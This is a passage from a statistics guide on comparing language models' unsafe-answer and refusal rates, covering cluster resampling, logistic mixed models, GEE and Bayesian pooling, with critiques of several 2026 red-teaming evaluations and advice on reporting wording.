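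The ratio of w to v differs between tests. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that random output usually added more uncertainty than the choice of questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from random output was typically more than twice the standard error from the choice of questions. On a test of reasoning about code, random output added more uncertainty at a temperature of 0.8 and the choice of questions added more at 0.2, but the total uncertainty was about the same. Wang studied only tests of correctness, so a safety researcher should first measure both variances in a small trial.

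The prompts can come from a generator, a log of user requests, or an existing collection, which is where the harmful prompts in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* came from. Rare harms need a larger share of the sample than of the population. If 1% of requests concern weapons, a simple random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about ten of them. The researcher can instead draw 200 weapons requests and 800 others at random, then give the two groups weights of 1% and 99% in the overall rate. The weapons results are then precise enough to report separately.

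### Shuffling and resampling whole clusters

If a suite contains several versions of each request, and the researcher wants to make a claim about other requests, the request is the unit to resample. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases. In each round, the researcher draws requests at random, with replacement, keeps every answer to all versions of each one, and recalculates the difference. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of these differences forms the interval.

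A permutation test needs the same change. To test three models with Q, the researcher shuffles the order of the models once per cluster and applies that order to every prompt in the cluster. Duplicating every prompt then doubles Q in both the real table and the shuffled ones, so the p-value does not change.

For two models, this means reversing or keeping the sign of a cluster's difference. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied repairs to programs that had stopped working correctly after software updates. Several of their tasks could concern the same documented change, so they treated each change as a cluster and averaged over its tasks. For 15 new clusters, they compared two checks for deciding whether to release a repair, using every repair that could be built from a fixed menu of code fragments. Adding one unusual test input lowered the share of wrong repairs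 released from 47.1% to 6.1%, with a p-value of 0.002 after Holm's correction.

Fifteen clusters allow 2^15, or 32,768, patterns of signs, so a computer can check them all. Five clusters allow only 32, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A suite built from five templates therefore can't give a significant result at the 0.05 level in this test, even if it contains thousands of prompts and one model is worse on every template.

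Averaging within clusters gives a cluster of two prompts the same weight as a cluster of twenty. A researcher who wants every prompt to count equally should add up the differences within each cluster instead, then apply the same sign changes to the sums.

### A logistic mixed model, step by step

A logistic mixed model is a regression that estimates several kinds of variation together. It uses log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. For language model j and prompt i,

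log-odds of an unsafe answer = μ + αj + ui + vij.

The starting point μ is the log-odds that a reference model gives an unsafe answer to a typical prompt. If model A is the reference and μ is −2, A's probability of giving an unsafe answer to that prompt is 12%.

The model effect αj shifts a language model's log-odds on every prompt. If B's effect is 0.5, B's probability on a typical prompt is 18%.

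The prompt effect ui makes a prompt harder or easier for all the models. For a jailbreak with an effect of 1.5, the probabilities rise to 38% for A and 50% for B.

The model-by-prompt effect vij is specific to one model on one prompt. If B's training covered this jailbreak, vij might be −1 for B on this prompt. B's probability would then fall to 27%, and B would be safer than A on this prompt even though it is less safe in general.

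The software estimates αj separately for each language model. It usually treats ui and vij as random draws from two normal distributions with a mean of zero, and estimates how widely each varies.

Leaving out vij can make the results look much too certain. All ten answers from model B to one jailbreak share the same model-by-prompt effect, but a regression without vij treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence after adjusting for the prompt's difficulty. In the 200-prompt example, the standard error would be about √((0.04 + 0.12)/2,000), or 0.9 points, instead of 1.6. The 3-point difference would then appear to be 3.4 standard errors from zero instead of 1.9. If the models had equal average rates, a nominal 5% test would wrongly find a difference about 28% of the time.

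When each model answers each prompt only once, leaving out the effect specific to each model-prompt pair does little harm, because no two answers share that effect. The data also could not distinguish it from random variation in the models' output.

Published studies differ on whether they let an effect vary between items. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) let the effect of telling a model to lie vary from question to question. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models under five kinds of pressure, gave each item only a difficulty shared across all five. Differences in difficulty were large, accounting for about 45% of the variation not explained by the other factors, but this analysis does not allow one kind of pressure to work unusually well on particular items. The study also resampled whole items to get intervals for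 its rates, and those intervals do allow for that possibility.

The model-by-prompt effect may be interesting in itself. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, divided the variation in models' answers into eight parts, including one for differences between models that depend on the topic. Such estimates can be imprecise. Its estimate for variation between languages, for example, was 1.01, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.3.

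Even with vij added, the regression still assumes that the prompts stand for a population. It assumes that each prompt's effects came from a normal distribution, and the standard error for αj describes how the estimate would vary with new prompts from that distribution. If red-teamers kept only prompts that worked on model A, the effect of that selection would be included in the estimate of A's model effect. For a claim about the suite alone, the formula w/(n × m) is simpler and requires no such distribution.

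The usual version also gives vij the same variance for every language model and treats the effects as independent. These assumptions fit poorly when the panel includes several closely related models. A researcher can add an effect for each combination of model family and prompt, but must then estimate more from the same data.

### Generalised estimating equations

GEE makes fewer assumptions about the prompts than a mixed model. Its robust standard errors allow for correlation between answers to the same prompt without a separate term for each cause. But GEE still treats the prompts, or clusters of them, as independent draws from a population, and its standard errors tend to be too small when there are few such prompts or clusters.

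GEE does not estimate how much the gap between two models varies across prompts, so it can't guide the choice between more prompts and more answers. Its odds ratios also compare the two language models' rates averaged over all prompts, whereas those from a mixed model compare the two on the same prompt. With differences in difficulty as large as in *Talked Out of the Truth*, an odds ratio of 2.7 on a given prompt corresponds to about 2.0 for the averaged rates. Both figures would be correct, but a reader might think that the two analyses disagreed. Converting the results to percentage points avoids this.

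Weidener and colleagues compared Anthropic's models with the others using ordinary logistic regression with standard errors clustered by prompt, which is close to GEE. They chose it over a mixed model partly because prompts accounted for only about 2% of the variation in refusals. This reason is weak, because when models refuse different prompts, the prompt effect shared across models can be small even though the effects specific to each model are large. The choice was still reasonable because clustered standard errors allow for both kinds of effect.

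### HiBayES: partial pooling with few repeats

Luettgau and colleagues fit mixed models with Bayesian methods. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each unknown quantity, and updates it with the data. Their models also use partial pooling, which pulls an estimate based on little data towards the estimates for similar tasks. They recommend this approach when evaluations are expensive and have fewer than about 20 results per group.

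Their most relevant example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. They ran o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 about ten times per task, and varied how much reasoning o1 and o3-mini could do. This produced 11,650 results. On most tasks, success rates were close to 0% or 100%.

They compared two regressions, both with effects for the language model, the difficulty level, the amount of reasoning and the task. The first, a binomial regression, assumed that these effects fully determined the probability of success. The second, a beta-binomial regression, let the probability for each combination of language model, task and reasoning level vary randomly around the value predicted by the effects. This extra variation serves much the same purpose as vij. The beta-binomial regression fitted the data better, which is evidence that shared task difficulty did not explain all the consistent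 successes and failures. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

Partial pooling can also change what an overall score means. In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right and 47% of 1,257 coding questions. Counting every question equally gives about 78%, while the HiBayES estimate is about 65%, midway between the two scores. The two figures differ because they weight the questions differently, as can happen with category quotas, so a report should give the weights it uses.

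One of the guide's rules could mislead safety researchers. Luettgau and colleagues say that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies completely inside the other's. But with only ten prompts, both models could have intervals from about 10% to 60% simply because there is too little data. To support a claim that two models are about equally safe, a researcher should choose a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and check that the whole interval for the difference between their refusal rates falls within it.

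### Eight model releases on one set of prompts

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared two generations of models from four developers on the same 726 prompts. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote the prompts as 363 pairs, each with a text-only version and one with an image. Each model answered every prompt once. Annotators then rated the harmfulness of the 5,808 answers on a five-point scale, giving 82,256 ratings.

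| Developer | Attack success, earlier model | Attack success, later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | 19% | 27% |
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5) | 9% | 19% |
| Mistral (Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large) | 62% | 55% |
| Alibaba (Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni) | 39% | 34% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but reports the same changes between generations.

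Using the same prompts for both generations is a strength, because a change in the prompts cannot explain a change in the rates. The statistical analysis is weaker. Ford and colleagues fitted a mixed model to the individual ratings, with random effects for the prompt and the annotator but none for the combination of model and prompt. The regression therefore treats the 14 or so ratings of each answer as independent once it has allowed for the prompt and the annotator, even though they all depend on the same text.

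The reported precision is far too high as a result. On the prompts with images, the estimated gap between Pixtral 12B and GPT-4o is 66 standard errors. With one yes/no result per model on each prompt, the square root of McNemar's statistic could not exceed √363, or about 19, even if Pixtral had failed on all 363 prompts and GPT-4o on none. Harm ratings contain more detail than yes/no labels, but rating the same answer repeatedly does not add new answers. The software also failed to converge fully, meaning it had not settled on final estimates.

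The largest changes are convincing without the regression. If we count each prompt as one yes/no result and ignore the pairing between models, the standard error of Claude's 10-point increase is about 1.8 points. Even if both versions of each request always gave the same result, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and the increase would be four times that. Under the same cautious assumption, Qwen's 5-point decrease would be only 1.4 times its standard error.

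These standard errors treat the 363 requests as a random sample, though the red-teamers did not draw them at random. They also leave out differences between annotators, which matter because 17 people rated the earlier models and 12 rated the later ones.

### Where Q is the better choice

Q suits a study that has one answer from each model per prompt and is meant only to test whether the models differ at all. It doesn't require choosing priors or assuming that prompt difficulty is normally distributed. If the answers are independent, a shuffling test gives an exact p-value for the null hypothesis of equal refusal probabilities. Readers can also check Q from the table of zeros and ones. A mixed model adds little here because one answer per prompt can't show how much of a disagreement is due to random output.

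Latif and colleagues resampled whole prompts when they had eight answers to each, and used McNemar's test when they had one. In the single-answer part of the study, they tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model with step-by-step reasoning off and on. Among prompts answered in both modes, the rate of unsafe answers was 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 percentage points higher with reasoning on, from the smallest model to the largest. The first three increases were significant.

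Cochran's Q is a poor choice if some of the models are closely related, if the prompts form clusters, or if the researcher has to reduce many answers to one label.

### Wording that fits the evidence

A report can usually avoid overclaiming by naming the prompts and the source of randomness in the same sentence as the result. The table shows such wording for the invented examples.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
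|---|---|
| One greedy run | "With greedy decoding, model A gave 30 unsafe answers to these 200 prompts and model C gave 44. Only A failed on 6 prompts, and only C on 20." |
| Q with one random answer per prompt | "The models' chances of an unsafe answer differed on at least one of these 200 prompts (Q = 7.8, 2 degrees of freedom, p = 0.02; 40 informative prompts)." |
| Ten answers per prompt, fixed suite | "On these 200 prompts, model B's unsafe-output rate was 3.0 points higher than A's (95% interval 1.5 to 4.5, allowing for random output)." |
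| Ten answers per prompt, random sample | "For requests in the March log, we estimate that B's rate is 3.0 points higher than A's (95% interval −0.2 to 6.2). The data do not settle which model is safer." |

A researcher with a curated suite can also report the wider interval, but should call it "the uncertainty if these prompts were a random sample of similar ones" and describe how the prompts were chosen. None of the results in the table is enough to support the claim "Model A is safer than model C", because that claim isn't limited to the prompts, judge and settings that were tested.

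Researchers who get a nonsignificant result can say that they found no significant difference, but they can call the models equally safe only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a difference that would matter.
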